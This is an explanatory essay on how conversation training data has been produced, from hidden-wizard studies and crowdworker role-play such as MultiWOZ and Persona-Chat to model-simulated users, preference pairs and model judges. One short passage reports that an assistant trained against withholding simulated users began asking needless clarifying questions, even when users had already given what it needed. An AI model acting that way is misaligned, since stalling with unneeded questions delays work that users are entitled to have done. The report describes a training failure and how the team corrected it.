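# From human Wizard-of-Oz role-play to model-simulated conversations in dialogue training data

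## What conversation training data is and who can write it

Conversation training data consists of example conversations that developers use to build systems that talk with people, such as ticket-booking programs, customer-service bots and general assistants like ChatGPT. Each example has two sides, one from a person who wants something and one from the system that responds. From the 1980s until about 2022, people wrote most of both sides. In the early experiments, a researcher sat out of sight and typed the computer's replies. Later, dataset builders paid crowdworkers, who take small jobs through online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, to act out the two parts. Since 2023, language models, which are programs that predict text, have written both sides more and more often, making conversations cheap and plentiful. But people had contributed more than text, and how much of that contribution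 was lost when models replaced them is still disputed.

### A conversation and its hidden goal

In an invented example, Ines opens a travel assistant and types "trains to the city thurs morning". The assistant lists departures at 8:02, 8:40 and 9:15. She asks whether the 8:40 requires a change, and the assistant replies that it does, with four minutes between trains. She writes "no good. anything direct?" The assistant offers the 8:02, which is direct, and she answers "ok that one".

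Ines's four messages are user turns, and the three replies are assistant turns. Her goal does not appear in any of the seven. She has to get her father to a hospital appointment at ten, and he walks with a frame and cannot cross a station in four minutes.

Researchers who build booking systems often write the goal down in a fixed form. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (Gao, Galley and Li, 2018) describes a cinema customer's goal as two lists. One holds what the customer already knows (three people, tomorrow, *Batman vs. Superman*), and the other holds blanks to fill, such as the theatre and the start time. The booking system isn't given either list and must infer both from the messages. Ines's goal would fit this form badly, because the designer of a timetable service probably wouldn't have included a blank for a walking frame.

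Chat systems store an exchange like hers as a list of messages, each labeled with a role. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, defines this format and assigns the model only the assistant role. The labels mark positions in the exchange but don't establish who wrote each message. OpenAI also uses the user role as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model", and developers may submit assistant messages that the assistant never produced. A file of Ines's conversation would look the same if a crowdworker or another model had made her up.

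### How developers use the data

A base model is a language model that has had only its first and largest round of training, on text of every kind, and it can only continue the text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, compares how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base supplies George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI produced by training that same base model further, is an instruction-tuned model. It treats the input as a request, answers in two sentences and stops.

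Most of that change in manner begins with supervised fine-tuning, further training of a model to reproduce example responses. The arithmetic is the same as in the first round. The model assigns a probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word), and training lowers the loss

L = − Σ log p(token | everything before it).

The difference is which tokens the sum includes. Developers usually count only the tokens in assistant turns and mask the rest, so a model training on Ines's conversation receives "no good. anything direct?" as input but is trained to predict only the reply about the 8:02. Some developers count every assistant turn and some only the last. Even a small dataset can have a visible effect. In an exercise by Lambert, a small base model trains on No Robots, about ten thousand examples by human writers, and within a few hundred steps it goes from rambling to giving short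 answers and then stopping.

It matters who writes the user turns, even though they are masked, because those turns determine which situations the assistant is trained to handle. If the data contains only patient users with complete requests, the assistant gets no training in responding to a user who says "no good". Lambert advises choosing prompts that resemble the ones the finished model will receive.

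Preference data are records of which of several responses a person or a model judged better. Their appeal is that telling a good answer from a bad one is easier than writing a good one. The winner may still be wrong, only less wrong than its rival. Developers commonly fit a reward model, a second model that gives each response a score r, so that the probability of preferring response A to response B is

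P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 88 per cent. Only the difference counts, so the scores don't measure whether either answer was useful in absolute terms. The assistant is then trained to produce responses that score highly.

Preference pairs can also be made without anyone comparing the responses. In some of the training pairs in *TurnWise* (2026), a response from GPT-4.1 is labeled as preferred and one from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo as rejected. In others, the preferred response comes from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected one from a model in the same family about a fiftieth of its size. This shortcut is sensible because the stronger model usually writes the better reply, but the labels reflect which model wrote each response, not a reader's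 judgment.

In reinforcement learning, the assistant acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. In dialogue, the environment is the user, who responds to what the assistant writes. Gao and colleagues describe a simple scheme that gives +1 at the end of a conversation that solved the user's problem and −1 at the end of one that failed. Designers can also add a penalty of 1 point per turn to discourage unnecessarily long conversations.

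Rewarding the whole conversation makes different behaviour worthwhile. Had the assistant asked Ines at the outset whether she could manage a change, she would have been done sooner, yet a score for that reply alone would probably have favoured the list of trains. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, use the case of someone who wants an engaging article. Drafting a conclusion at once looks helpful, but asking whether it should keep the introduction's tone may lead to a better article. They therefore value a response m, given the conversation so far h and the user's goal g, by the average outcome of the conversations that could follow it:

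MR(m | h, g) = E[ R*(h + m + future turns | g) ].

R* adds up success at the task, a penalty for length and a model's rating of the interaction.

The expectation in that formula is hard to estimate in practice because it requires continuing the same conversation several times from the same point, repeatedly during training, and no real user would agree to do that. Wu and colleagues therefore use a user simulator, a program that produces user turns in place of a person. They use a role-playing simulator, which is an assistant model instructed to act as a user. The alternative is a learned user simulator, a model trained on messages that real users wrote.

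In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026), a model reads a real conversation and summarises what the user wanted. The simulator receives the summary and pursues that goal for up to five exchanges with the assistant, which sees only the messages. Two language models acting as judges then read the conversation and the summary, and each gives a score from 0 to 10. The average of the two scores is the reward. This setup reproduces Ines's situation fairly well because the goal is hidden from the assistant but shown to the judges, although the judges know the goal only through another model's summary.

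These uses overlap. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) uses one set of simulated conversations for all of them, keeping the top-ranked responses for fine-tuning, pairing better responses with worse ones for preference data, and using the scores directly in reinforcement learning. Masking also carries over from one use to another. In *MIMESIS* (2026), the assistant trains against a learned simulator whose messages are included in the conversation history but excluded from the loss.

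### Four jobs

Producing any of these conversations involves choosing the goal, writing the user turns, writing the assistant turns, and judging the result. Ines chooses the goal, writes the user turns, and does some of the judging. A dataset builder can give each of the four jobs to a different party, and the arrangements used since the 1980s differ mainly in who does each job.

| Arrangement | Chooses the goal | Writes the user turns | Writes the assistant turns | Judges the result |
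|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden wizard | The user, or a researcher who sets a task | A person who believes the system is automatic | A hidden person, wholly or in part | The user and the researcher |
| Role-play by two crowdworkers | A script | One crowdworker | Another crowdworker | Checks set by the dataset builders |
| Software plan in human wording | Software | Crowdworkers, rewording the plan | Crowdworkers, rewording the plan | Checks set by the dataset builders |
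| Trainer playing both parts | The trainer | The trainer | The trainer, with suggestions from a model | Trainers, by ranking responses |
| Logs of real use | The user | The user | A model | The user, in passing |
| Self-chat | A seed question or topic, from people or a model | A model | A model | Filters, a model or nobody |
| Simulated user in reinforcement learning | A written task, or a model's summary of a real request | A user simulator | The assistant in training | Mostly model judges |

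The term "wizard" in the top row comes from *The Wizard of Oz*. In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden person plays all or part of a computer system that the user believes is automatic. The person is hidden because people adjust their language to the listener and would write differently to someone they knew was human, according to *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (De Vries, Bahdanau and Manning, 2020). Dataset builders later kept the name for role-play in which both people know about the arrangement. Self-chat, near the bottom, is conversation data in which models write both the user and assistant turns.

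Models have taken over some of the four jobs more than others. According to Lambert, they have largely replaced people in writing example responses, where stronger models now outdo most human writers at scale. The shift is less settled for preference judgments. Academic comparisons find that model-made preferences work about as well as human ones, but the leading companies still treat human preferences as a competitive advantage. The risks of giving models most of the jobs include model collapse, in which models lose rare content as each generation trains on model-written text, and self-preference, in which a judge tends to overrate its own outputs.

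Current systems combine human and model contributions. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training that takes some prompts from WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with OpenAI's models, and adds simulated users for tasks that run over several turns. Model judges supply much of the reward. Every two weeks, human annotators rate new responses to 200–300 prompts, with five annotators rating each pair, and the team uses the results to recalibrate the judges. Calling such data "synthetic" or "human" is therefore not very informative unless the label specifies which part of the work it refers to.

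### What people supply besides text

Human grounding is a conversation's connection to a person who really needs something, knows things the assistant does not, and has to live with the result. An example dialogue in Gao and colleagues shows what can happen without it. A customer asks for two cinema tickets, the system reports that it has booked three, and the customer says thank you. This may just be a mistake in preparing the example, but someone paying for the seats would have objected.

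The user distribution is the range of requests, wordings and behaviours found among real users, and how often each occurs. De Vries and colleagues illustrate it with visual question answering, in which a system answers questions about a picture. The goal of helping blind people partly inspired one large dataset, but its questions came from sighted crowdworkers who were told to stump "a smart robot". Another project collected questions from blind people about photographs they had taken themselves. These questions were conversational and sometimes incomplete, and 21 per cent of them required reading text in the picture. Many of the photographs were too poor to provide an answer. Existing models performed poorly on this second dataset, especially on questions that required reading text.

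A value signal is anything in the data that shows what a person cares about, approves or rejects. Ines's "no good" is one, and real conversations contain many. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that, in 109 conversations labelled turn by turn, feedback made up more than half of the user messages at later turns of the longer conversations. Training on this feedback gave mixed results, perhaps because "no good" doesn't specify whether the problem was the change, the hour or the price.

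A dataset can lose any one of these and keep the others, because they depend on different jobs. The careful wizard studies of the 1970s and 1980s came close to the intended use, but most of them, as de Vries and colleagues note, collected between tens and hundreds of utterances, far too few to cover a user distribution. Learned simulators pick up the wording of real users from the logs, but according to *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) they are "extremely poor" at acting out the goal they receive. A developer who keeps only Ines's first message, then has one model answer it and another score the answer, still has a real request in a real user's words but loses her objection to the 8:40.

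Some of Reflection AI's simulated users deliberately held back information so that the assistant would learn to ask for it. The assistant then began asking questions even in conversations where users had already given it what it needed. The team corrected this when judging responses, by adding penalties for unnecessary follow-up questions and for asking for clarification instead of answering. It weighted each penalty by how precisely it matched human labels.

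## Kelley's calendar study: a hidden human plays the computer

In the early 1980s J. F. Kelley, a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, built an appointment calendar program for people who had hardly used a computer. They typed what they wanted in ordinary English, such as "get Missy from school at 3:30 pm on 4/29/82". Designers of such programs usually began with a grammar, a set of rules for the sentences they expected. *An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Information Applications* (1984) calls this the "armchair" method. Kelley started instead from what users actually typed. Since there was no working program to type to yet, he played the program himself, out of sight.

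### Phasing out the wizard

The work had six steps. Kelley first interviewed 23 business professionals about how they kept their calendars, and the interviews changed the design. For example, some people refused to think about when a future appointment might end, though a programmer would naturally have required an ending time for every appointment. He then wrote the functions that store, find and change appointments. At that point the program, which he named CAL (Calendar Access Language), had a working database but could not read English.

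In the third step, Kelley stood in for the missing language processor. The participant sat at a terminal in one room and Kelley sat in another, where he read each request, recoded it and entered it into the database. He used the requests he collected to write a first language processor, which went through each message twice looking for known words and phrases, without analyzing the grammar. Kelley (2018), in *Wizard of Oz (WoZ)*, traces this approach loosely to Eliza, Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation of a psychotherapist.

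Fifteen people then used the program for one session each, and Kelley intervened only where it made a mistake. A second screen showed him their keystrokes as they typed, so he could prepare before a message arrived. After every session he extended the dictionaries and the code to cover what that person had typed, and he reran difficult requests from earlier sessions to check that the changes hadn't broken anything. He treated each breakdown as the designer's failure, so if people typed 7;30 because a semicolon doesn't need the shift key, CAL would have to accept semicolons. The first participant used 55 different words, all new to the dictionary, and the second used 40, of which 22 were new. After about ten sessions the dictionary had almost stopped growing, and after the fifteenth Kelley stopped intervening.

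For the final test, six new people used CAL with no wizard behind it, and Kelley left the program unchanged from one session to the next. Between them they stored 87 appointments. The success rate depends on what counts as a failure:

| Failures counted | Running total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CAL stored a wrong appointment | 3 | 97% |
| Also: CAL stored a wrong appointment, but the user noticed and corrected it | 5 | 94% |
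| Also: CAL detected its own confusion and gave up | 7 | 92% |
| Also: CAL misread the request, but a follow-up question cleared it up | 12 | 86% |

In 2018, Kelley recalled achieving better than 90 per cent recognition after only 16 trials. The 1984 paper reports fifteen development sessions, and three of its four rates are above 90 per cent, so his memory was close. More importantly, these rates cover only storing appointments, although the paper's abstract applies them to retrieval as well. All three of the worst errors came from one of the six participants, who typed "630" for "6:30", and this habit accounts for the whole gap between 97 per cent and a perfect score.

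CAL also failed on "ending after 6/83". None of the fifteen development users had written a date as a month and a year, and Kelley hadn't thought of it either. The program could handle only the kinds of input that its sample of users happened to produce.

### Earlier hidden experimenters

Kelley named the method but didn't originate it. Green and Wei-Haas (1985), in *The Wizard of Oz*, date the idea to 1975, when members of Alphonse Chapanis's communications laboratory at Johns Hopkins called it the "experimenter in the loop technique". The group first used it to compare typed and spoken requests to CHECKBOOK, W. Randolph Ford's program for managing a checking account. Participants who spoke began by "training" a supposed speech recogniser with set phrases, but an experimenter in another room was typing what they said. In 1981, John Gould and two co-workers at IBM demonstrated a "listening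 typewriter" that was really a skilled typist transcribing dictation heard through a headset.

Kelley credits Ford's CHECKBOOK program as a forerunner and says his own step was to use the interventions to improve the software until it could work without them. Green and Wei-Haas also count phasing out the wizard among his contributions. The distinction between the two programs may be less clear than that, since Good, Whiteside and colleagues, who developed an electronic mail system by the same cycle of hidden help and revision, cite both as earlier work. The method's name probably came from a graduate seminar, where someone asked what would happen if a participant saw the experimenter behind the curtain. Kelley answered that this was what happened to Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*.

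### Why people must believe in the machine

Kelley was surprised that the dictionary levelled off so soon, because in an earlier study he cites, people solving problems with one another had shared very little vocabulary. He suggests that his users may have known their calendars better than those people knew their assigned problems, or that people avoid unusual words when they think they are addressing a machine. His study couldn't separate the two explanations, since all his participants thought they were addressing a machine.

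Dahlbäck, Jönsson and Ahrenberg, in *Wizard of Oz Studies* (1993), build a general argument on the second idea. Speakers, even four-year-olds, adjust to their listeners because they want to be understood with as little effort as possible. A computer is an unusual listener, so conversations between people are an unreliable sample of what people will say to it. For example, people often phrase requests indirectly out of politeness, but a designer can't learn from human conversations whether they will do the same with a database. Recordings of people using existing programs are also unreliable, because those users have adapted to the programs' limits. The designer needs conversations with a more capable program than any that exists, and a hidden person can play the part of that program.

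Dahlbäck and colleagues argue against telling participants the truth and asking them to pretend. They say the differences show up in habits that speakers barely control and can't reproduce on request, such as how often they use pronouns and other words that refer back to something earlier. The researchers' interviews fit this account. When asked what a computer would find hardest, participants most often mentioned spelling and large vocabularies, and none mentioned pronouns. The participants' dialogues contained few spelling errors and many utterances that made sense only in light of earlier ones.

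The argument is strongest for grammar and the structure of dialogue, and its conclusion is only that human conversation can't be the *sole* starting point. It also implies that wizard data will become outdated. If people adapt their wording to what they believe a computer can do, their wording should change when that belief changes.

### Rules for wizards

It is hard to keep users believing that they are talking to a computer, because people type slowly, make small errors and answer the same question differently on different days. The wizards at Linköping University, where Dahlbäck and colleagues worked, used software with about forty pages of ready-made text arranged in menus. One menu item immediately sent "Wait" while the wizard looked for an answer. Other menus filled in database queries, which saved time and kept misspelled names from making a search fail.

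Dahlbäck and colleagues advise that the system behind the wizard be either finished or wholly simulated. They gave up on a program for property tax advice because it had gaps in its knowledge and they couldn't devise a task that avoided them. The task should have several acceptable outcomes, such as choosing wines for a dinner on a fixed budget. If the instructions specify what to look up, participants tend to repeat the experimenter's wording. Private topics also work badly, because people didn't want to bring their own tax planning to an experiment and an invented tax profile was too complicated to learn.

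Wizards need to know everything the system can provide, and they need rehearsal. Some applications took 20 to 40 pilot studies. Wizards shouldn't try to imitate a machine with limited understanding, because misunderstanding people consistently is extremely difficult. Researchers who want such limits should use software to filter the messages. Simulated advisers were the hardest to run because wizards struggled to give similar questions the same answer.

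### What was real and what was staged

None of Kelley's participants seriously doubted that a computer was acting alone, even when his typing errors appeared on their screens. Dahlbäck and colleagues report that two people voiced suspicions in a set of sixty dialogues. Half of those sixty participants knew from the start that they were talking to a person, so the fairer rate is two in thirty, which is still low.

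The participants' wording was real, but Kelley's instructions and CAL's sentences influenced some of it. Kelley handed out a two-page overview with sample requests, and about half of his participants relied on it. Seven said they modelled parts of their messages on CAL's sentences. Zoltan-Ford (1991), in *How to get people to say and type what computers can understand*, noticed something similar in CHECKBOOK, where 78 per cent of users' messages were statements like "I want to enter some cancelled checks". People usually give computers commands, but CHECKBOOK displayed long, chatty sentences, and she suspected its users were copying them.

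She tested this on 48 adults with an inventory program. Those who spoke to it used a microphone attached to a box labelled COMPUVOICE III, which contained coloured lights and lead weights, while a hidden experimenter entered their requests. Users averaged 4.94 words per message when the program wrote in full sentences and 3.08 when it wrote tersely. A dataset builder who changes the style of the wizard's script therefore changes the user turns as well as the assistant turns.

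Kelley's tasks were partly genuine. His participants, who included a Jesuit priest, a symphony conductor and a senator's appointments secretary, entered their own engagements for the next two weeks, so their requests were closer to real life than an invented errand would be. But he had asked for at least ten appointments, and if someone made no changes, he dictated one over the intercom, asking them to pretend that Bob Jones wanted to move a meeting. The session lasted about an hour, and participants didn't have to rely on the calendar afterward.

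The Linköping participants were acting throughout, an objection Dahlbäck and colleagues take seriously. A woman who is only pretending to buy a holiday in Greece might compare fewer alternatives than a real customer because she wants to finish the session, but her use of pronouns would probably be the same. This seems right, and it makes staged tasks decent evidence of how people phrase a request but weak evidence of what they want or when they would refuse an offer.

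The system's competence was also staged, since a human was interpreting what early participants wrote. Kelley's final step was a good check on whether this affected their wording. Six people used CAL without his help, and their wording was still close enough to the earlier sample for the program to handle. A wizard study that skips this step can't show whether people would write the same way to the finished product.

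All this care kept the samples small. Kelley's program was based on a few dozen people at most, and the Linköping group had about 150 dialogues across nine systems. Norman Fraser and Nigel Gilbert, reviewing the method for speech systems, objected on ethical grounds to deceiving participants about whom they were talking to. Dahlbäck and colleagues respond that researchers can explain the deception afterwards and offer to destroy the recording. None of their participants complained, but people who have just enjoyed an experiment tend to judge it leniently.

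### Callers with a journey to plan

Moore and Browning (1992), in *Results of an Exercise to Collect 'Genuine' Spoken Enquiries Using WOZ Techniques*, tried to collect enquiries without staging a task. They ran a telephone service that planned car journeys for staff of Britain's Defence Research Agency, and held the main trial just before Easter, when many people would be travelling. The advertisements gave two numbers and didn't mention computers or an experiment. The same operator answered both lines, speaking normally on one. On the other, the operator spoke through a device that made the voice robotic, paused before replying and tried to avoid every "um". Both lines used commercial route-planning software, so callers could get a real route.

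The service ran for five weeks, including a pilot, and received 66 calls, 47 of them to the wizard. In the main trial, calls to the wizard lasted two to three minutes, while calls to the ordinary operator lasted about four. Callers to the wizard were more businesslike and hesitated less. These differences support the claim that people talk differently to machines, but the wizard also confirmed requests more often than the operator did and answered questions about the service with a stock reply, which may partly explain the callers' brisk manner. Unexpectedly, callers in the pilot seemed more polite to the supposed machine than to the person.

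In the main trial, about a quarter of callers to the wizard hung up without speaking. Moore and Browning couldn't tell whether the robotic voice had put them off or they had given up before anyone answered. A staged laboratory study would probably have missed this behaviour, because volunteers who come to test a system are unlikely to leave before the first question. Another caller mistook the wizard for an answering machine and left a message.

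Hidden wizards could also collect genuine requests in large numbers. *Knowledge Collection for Natural Language Spoken Dialog Systems* (Ammicht, Gorin and Alonso, 1999) describes an AT&T project that put a hidden wizard on live customer-service calls, because scripted laboratory scenarios typically produced unnatural phrasing. The software proposed each action and the wizard could accept or override it, which also labelled the caller's request for later development. One trial collected 12,000 utterances in two weeks. The project had to give every caller the service they had rung for, and it depended on a company that already had thousands of customers calling. The callers didn't know they were in an experiment, so they couldn't ask for their recordings to be destroyed.

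## MultiWOZ: two crowdworkers play user and assistant

AT&T could put a hidden wizard on its telephone lines because customers were already calling. University researchers seldom have customers, and by the mid-2010s they needed far more conversations than Kelley had collected, because they were training neural networks, programs that learn a task from large numbers of examples. They also needed each conversation labelled to show what the user wanted at each point. MultiWOZ, short for Multi-Domain Wizard-of-Oz, became the most widely used collection of such labelled conversations. In *MultiWOZ*, Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues (2018) describe its 10,438 typed conversations, which crowdworkers wrote as a tourist visiting Cambridge, England, and a clerk at an information centre. The earlier labelled collections they compare it with contain 600 to 2,425 conversations each.

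### One message per worker

The method came from a smaller project by an overlapping group at Cambridge University. Wen, Vandyke and colleagues (2016), in *A Network-based End-to-End Trainable Task-oriented Dialogue System*, collected conversations about finding a restaurant through two web pages on Amazon Mechanical Turk. A worker on the user's page saw a task, such as finding a Chinese restaurant in the north of the city, read the conversation so far and typed the next message. A worker on the wizard's page read the same conversation, entered the user's latest requirements in a form, looked at the matching restaurants in a database of 99, and typed a reply. Each worker wrote a single message and left, so many conversations could advance at once and nobody had to wait for a partner. The group collected about 680 conversations, a few of them unfinished, in about three days for about $400.

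The wizard used the form to search the database, and the form also recorded the dialogue state, which is the set of constraints the user has given so far. A booking system has to work out this state from the messages, a task called dialogue state tracking. The forms supplied the correct answers for training, so nobody had to label the conversations afterwards.

MultiWOZ extended this to seven domains: hotels, restaurants, attractions, trains, taxis, hospitals and the police. Of its conversations, 7,032 cover more than one domain. It used 1,249 workers. Budzianowski and colleagues give no total cost. Wen and colleagues had paid about 13 cents a message. At that rate, MultiWOZ would have cost about $19,000, though the pay may have differed.

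Dialogue acts, which record what a message does, such as requesting a date or informing someone of a price, needed separate labeling work. In the first trials, workers' agreement averaged 0.704 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, but many labels were very poor. The group then admitted only workers who had passed two tests, and agreement rose to 0.884. The dialogue state, by contrast, came from what a single wizard had entered at each turn.

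### A hotel for six people

Each conversation began with a goal that software assembled by drawing at random from a list of slots, which are attributes such as area or price range, and their possible values. The software then used fixed sentences to turn the goal into instructions. In an example that de Vries and colleagues reproduce, the worker must find a cheap place to stay that "should be in the type of hotel", with free parking and free wifi. The worker must then book it for six people and three nights from Tuesday, try two nights if the booking fails, and get a reference number. The web page showed the instructions in stages to avoid overwhelming the workers.

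The opening message follows the instructions almost word for word: "am looking for a place to to stay that has cheap price range". The wizard asks about the area. The user has no preference but remembers the parking. After the wizard finds one suitable hotel, the user supplies the booking details, learns that the booking has failed, and falls back on two nights. A careful wizard would have built up this dialogue state:

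| What the user has just conveyed | Entries added or changed in the state |
|---|---|
| Wants a cheap hotel | price = cheap; type = hotel |
| Doesn't mind about the area; needs parking | area = don't care; parking = yes |
| Accepts the hotel and gives the booking details | people = 6; nights = 3; day = Tuesday |
| Will take a shorter stay | nights = 2 |

The instructions included wifi, but the user books the hotel without asking about it. This is an understandable slip by someone working through a list, and it had no consequences for the worker. A guest who had to send files from the hotel would probably have remembered.

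### What changed from the laboratory

MultiWOZ dropped Kelley's deception, since its wizards played a human clerk. If Dahlbäck and colleagues were right about how people adapt to a listener, the user turns in MultiWOZ are closer to what people write to a clerk than to what they write to a program. De Vries and colleagues don't count this against such datasets, because they doubt that people in 2020 would easily mistake a slow human typist for a machine. It may still be possible to recreate the illusion. *CRWIZ* (2020) describes a crowdsourcing tool in which the wizard picks from ready-made replies, much as the Linköping wizards did, which helps the other worker believe that no human is answering.

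The assigned goals were a bigger change. Kelley's participants entered their own engagements, whereas a MultiWOZ worker asked for six beds because that was the goal shown on screen. Different workers may also have played the user within one conversation, with one asking for parking and another settling for two nights. Budzianowski and colleagues found few incoherent conversations, so reading the history was evidently enough to keep the facts consistent, but it was unlikely to make workers impatient with a clerk they had never dealt with.

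In *Crowd-sourced Collection of Task-Oriented Human-Human Dialogues in a Multi-Domain Scenario*, Braunschweiler, Papadakos and colleagues paired crowdworkers with nine trained wizards and kept each pair together for a whole live chat. In four and a half months they collected 3,010 usable conversations about hotels, restaurants, museums and shops in Japan. They discarded about a thousand others, most of them because the worker left partway through. In the conversations they kept, they corrected spelling and replaced slang such as "thnx". Live chats can capture people losing interest and typing carelessly, as real users do, but discarding and correcting removed much of this behavior. MultiWOZ has a similar gap, since its validation and test sets contain only conversations that completed the task and so don't test how a system handles users who give up.

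### Repairing the labels

The original release, now called version 2.0, had many errors in its dialogue states. Some wizards had entered a value several turns late, put "Thursday" in the slot for a departure time, or typed "cent" for "centre". For *MultiWOZ 2.1*, Eric, Goel and colleagues (2019) had workers go through the conversations turn by turn. The corrections changed over 32 per cent of the state labels, across 40 per cent of the turns.

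Yet over 98 per cent of the individual slot values stayed the same. The two figures are compatible because each state has up to 37 slots, most of them empty, and one bad slot makes the whole state wrong. If errors at that rate had fallen independently, the share of states with at least one would have been

1 − 0.9816³⁷ ≈ 0.50.

The actual share was lower because errors clustered. A forgotten value, for instance, stays missing at every later turn.

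The most common correction, made 6,279 times, changed an empty slot to "don't care", the entry for the area in the hotel example. Wizards probably skipped it because an empty box and a box marked "don't care" bring up the same hotels. But the difference matters for a system trained on the labels, which should learn not to ask about the area again.

Eric and colleagues were surprised to find that all five of the state trackers they tested scored lower on the corrected data. On the usual measure, joint goal accuracy (the percentage of turns at which a model gets every slot right), the best tracker fell from 48.6 to 45.6 per cent. One reason was that the corrections restored "don't care" labels. Leaving those slots empty had matched the careless wizards' labels but now counted as wrong. One model's errors of this kind rose from 331 to 748.

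*MultiWOZ 2.2* (Zang, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) then changed the state labels for 17.3 per cent of user utterances, in 28.2 per cent of the conversations. Some of the old values had no basis in what the user had written. In one conversation the user asks for the hospital's address, but the label contains the acute medical assessment unit. Most of the changes only added other ways of writing a value, such as "6 pm" beside "18:00", so the 17.3 per cent overstates how often the wizards were wrong. Zang and colleagues trace many of the errors to text boxes where wizards could type anything. They recommend fixed menus for slots with few possible values and, for other slots, a form that rejects any value nobody has mentioned.

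In *Annotation Inconsistency and Entity Bias in MultiWOZ*, Qian, Beirami and colleagues (2021) found inconsistent annotations in about 70 per cent of the conversations. A better form wouldn't have solved this problem, because the wizards disagreed about what belongs in the state. In two nearly identical conversations, the clerk suggests All Saints Church and the user asks for more details. One wizard recorded the church's name and the other didn't, presumably because the user hadn't brought it up. Either policy is defensible, but a model can't learn both. When Qian and colleagues applied one policy throughout, the best tracker's joint goal accuracy rose from 56.0 to 67.4 per cent. Part of that gain comes from fairer scoring, because some answers that used to count as wrong now count as right.

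They blame the collection method, in which different workers labelled different dialogues by their own rules. Wen and colleagues had hoped for the opposite effect in their 2016 project, because they thought that reading earlier turns encouraged workers to learn from and correct one another. Perhaps it did within a conversation, but it couldn't make wizards consistent across ten thousand conversations.

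### Too many trains to Cambridge

Qian and colleagues also counted how often each value appears. Cambridge is the destination in half of the train conversations, although there are 13 possible destinations and an even spread would give each about 8 per cent. To compare slots, they used normalised entropy,

H = Σ rᵢ log_R(1 / rᵢ),

where rᵢ is the share of the i-th value and R is the number of values. The result is 0 if one value always appears and 1 if all are equally common. Train destinations score 0.753 and hotel internet only 0.225, because almost every user who mentions internet wants it.

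Models trained on these conversations learned the same bias. In one test conversation, the user gives only a day of travel, Wednesday, but the tracker adds Cambridge as the destination. Ordinary test scores didn't reveal the problem because the test conversations share the bias. Qian and colleagues therefore replaced the names and other values in the test set with ones that did not appear in the training data, and the model's joint goal accuracy fell from 56 to 27 per cent.

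Some of this imbalance is realistic, as they acknowledge, since visitors to Cambridge do take trains there.

The distributions of days of the week and party sizes are almost perfectly even (0.999), probably because the software drew them at random. Real travellers are unlikely to book for Tuesday as often as for Saturday.

### MultiDoGO: customers from the crowd, agents with training

In *Multi-Domain Goal-Oriented Dialogues (MultiDoGO)*, Peskov, Clarke and colleagues (2019) at Amazon kept crowdworkers as the customers but trained Amazon staff to play the agents. They collected 86,698 conversations about airlines, fast food, finance, insurance, media services and software. The customers had short instructions, while the agents had detailed ones that included which facts they needed before they could transfer money or close an account.

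Some of the customers' instructions also called for complications. Someone ordering at a drive-through had to ask for a burger and then switch to a chicken sandwich, and a bank customer had to make two requests at once. About 31,000 conversations include such scripted behaviour. A system trained on them gets practice with changes of mind, which MultiWOZ mostly limits to cases where the first choice is unavailable. But the designers set quotas for these changes, so the data can't show how often customers really change their minds, or why.

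Agents graded each conversation after it ended, and rated 81,594 of them good or excellent. At least two annotators then labelled each conversation selected for annotation, and the majority label was used. Peskov and colleagues thus obtained labels for the customer's intentions and the details given in 54,818 conversations, without relying on a form filled in by a busy wizard. The annotators still often disagreed about the agents' dialogue acts in the fast-food conversations, where agreement was only 0.314 when they labelled whole messages and 0.598 when they labelled single sentences.

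Although the agents were trained, the customers still had no real needs. Customers had instructions not to reveal personal information, so they had to invent the names and account details that the agents asked for. In a sample conversation, an airline passenger checking a seat for the next day gives the surname Turker, the usual nickname for a Mechanical Turk worker.

### Persona-Chat: a borrowed personality

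Crowdworkers also role-played conversations without a task. Chatbots of the time had no consistent personality, partly because they learned from dialogue by many different Twitter users or film characters. In *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) tried to give them one. Workers first wrote 1,155 personas, each with at least five short sentences such as "I am a vegetarian" and "I like swimming". Other workers, paired at random, each played a persona and tried to get to know their partner, producing 10,907 conversations.

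In an early trial, workers had only a list of facts about their characters to work from, and they talked too much about themselves. Zhang and colleagues added an instruction to ask questions as well as answer them, which seemed to help. They also worried that workers would copy the persona's sentences into the chat, since a model could then succeed by matching words. The software therefore rejected messages that copied too obviously, and another group of workers rewrote every persona in different words. The ban on reusing words led to some awkward sentences, as when one worker turned "My mother is a medical doctor" into "The woman who gave birth to me is a physician."

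A published example pairs an artist who has four children with a man whose wife no longer likes him and who has been to Mexico four times that year despite hating the food. They chat pleasantly about *Game of Thrones*, popcorn and Cheetos, but never mention the marriage or Mexico. The software set a minimum of six to eight messages per person, so the conversations don't show when two strangers would have stopped talking on their own.

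People who tried chatbots trained on this data found them more engaging than models trained on Twitter or film subtitles. The invented personas also protected the workers' privacy. However, the dataset isn't evidence of anyone's tastes, because a worker who typed "I hate Mexican food" may love it.

### Does role-play resemble real use?

De Vries and colleagues call the general problem low ecological validity, meaning that results from the data may not hold when people use the system in practice. They mainly criticize MultiWOZ for its scripts. Finding a hotel never takes more than two attempts, because the instructions always supply an alternative that works. Users finish each booking before starting the next, so nobody reconsiders a restaurant after seeing the train times. The scripts also influence the wording. One worker, told to find Chinese food in the south, wrote "I need a place to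 dine at in the south that serves chinese", where most people would probably have written "Chinese restaurant".

*Building a Conversational Agent Overnight with Dialogue Self-Play* (2018) describes a related problem. A crowdworker may give every constraint in one message, while a real user might not. The paper's solution is to have software plan the conversation and leave only the wording to people.

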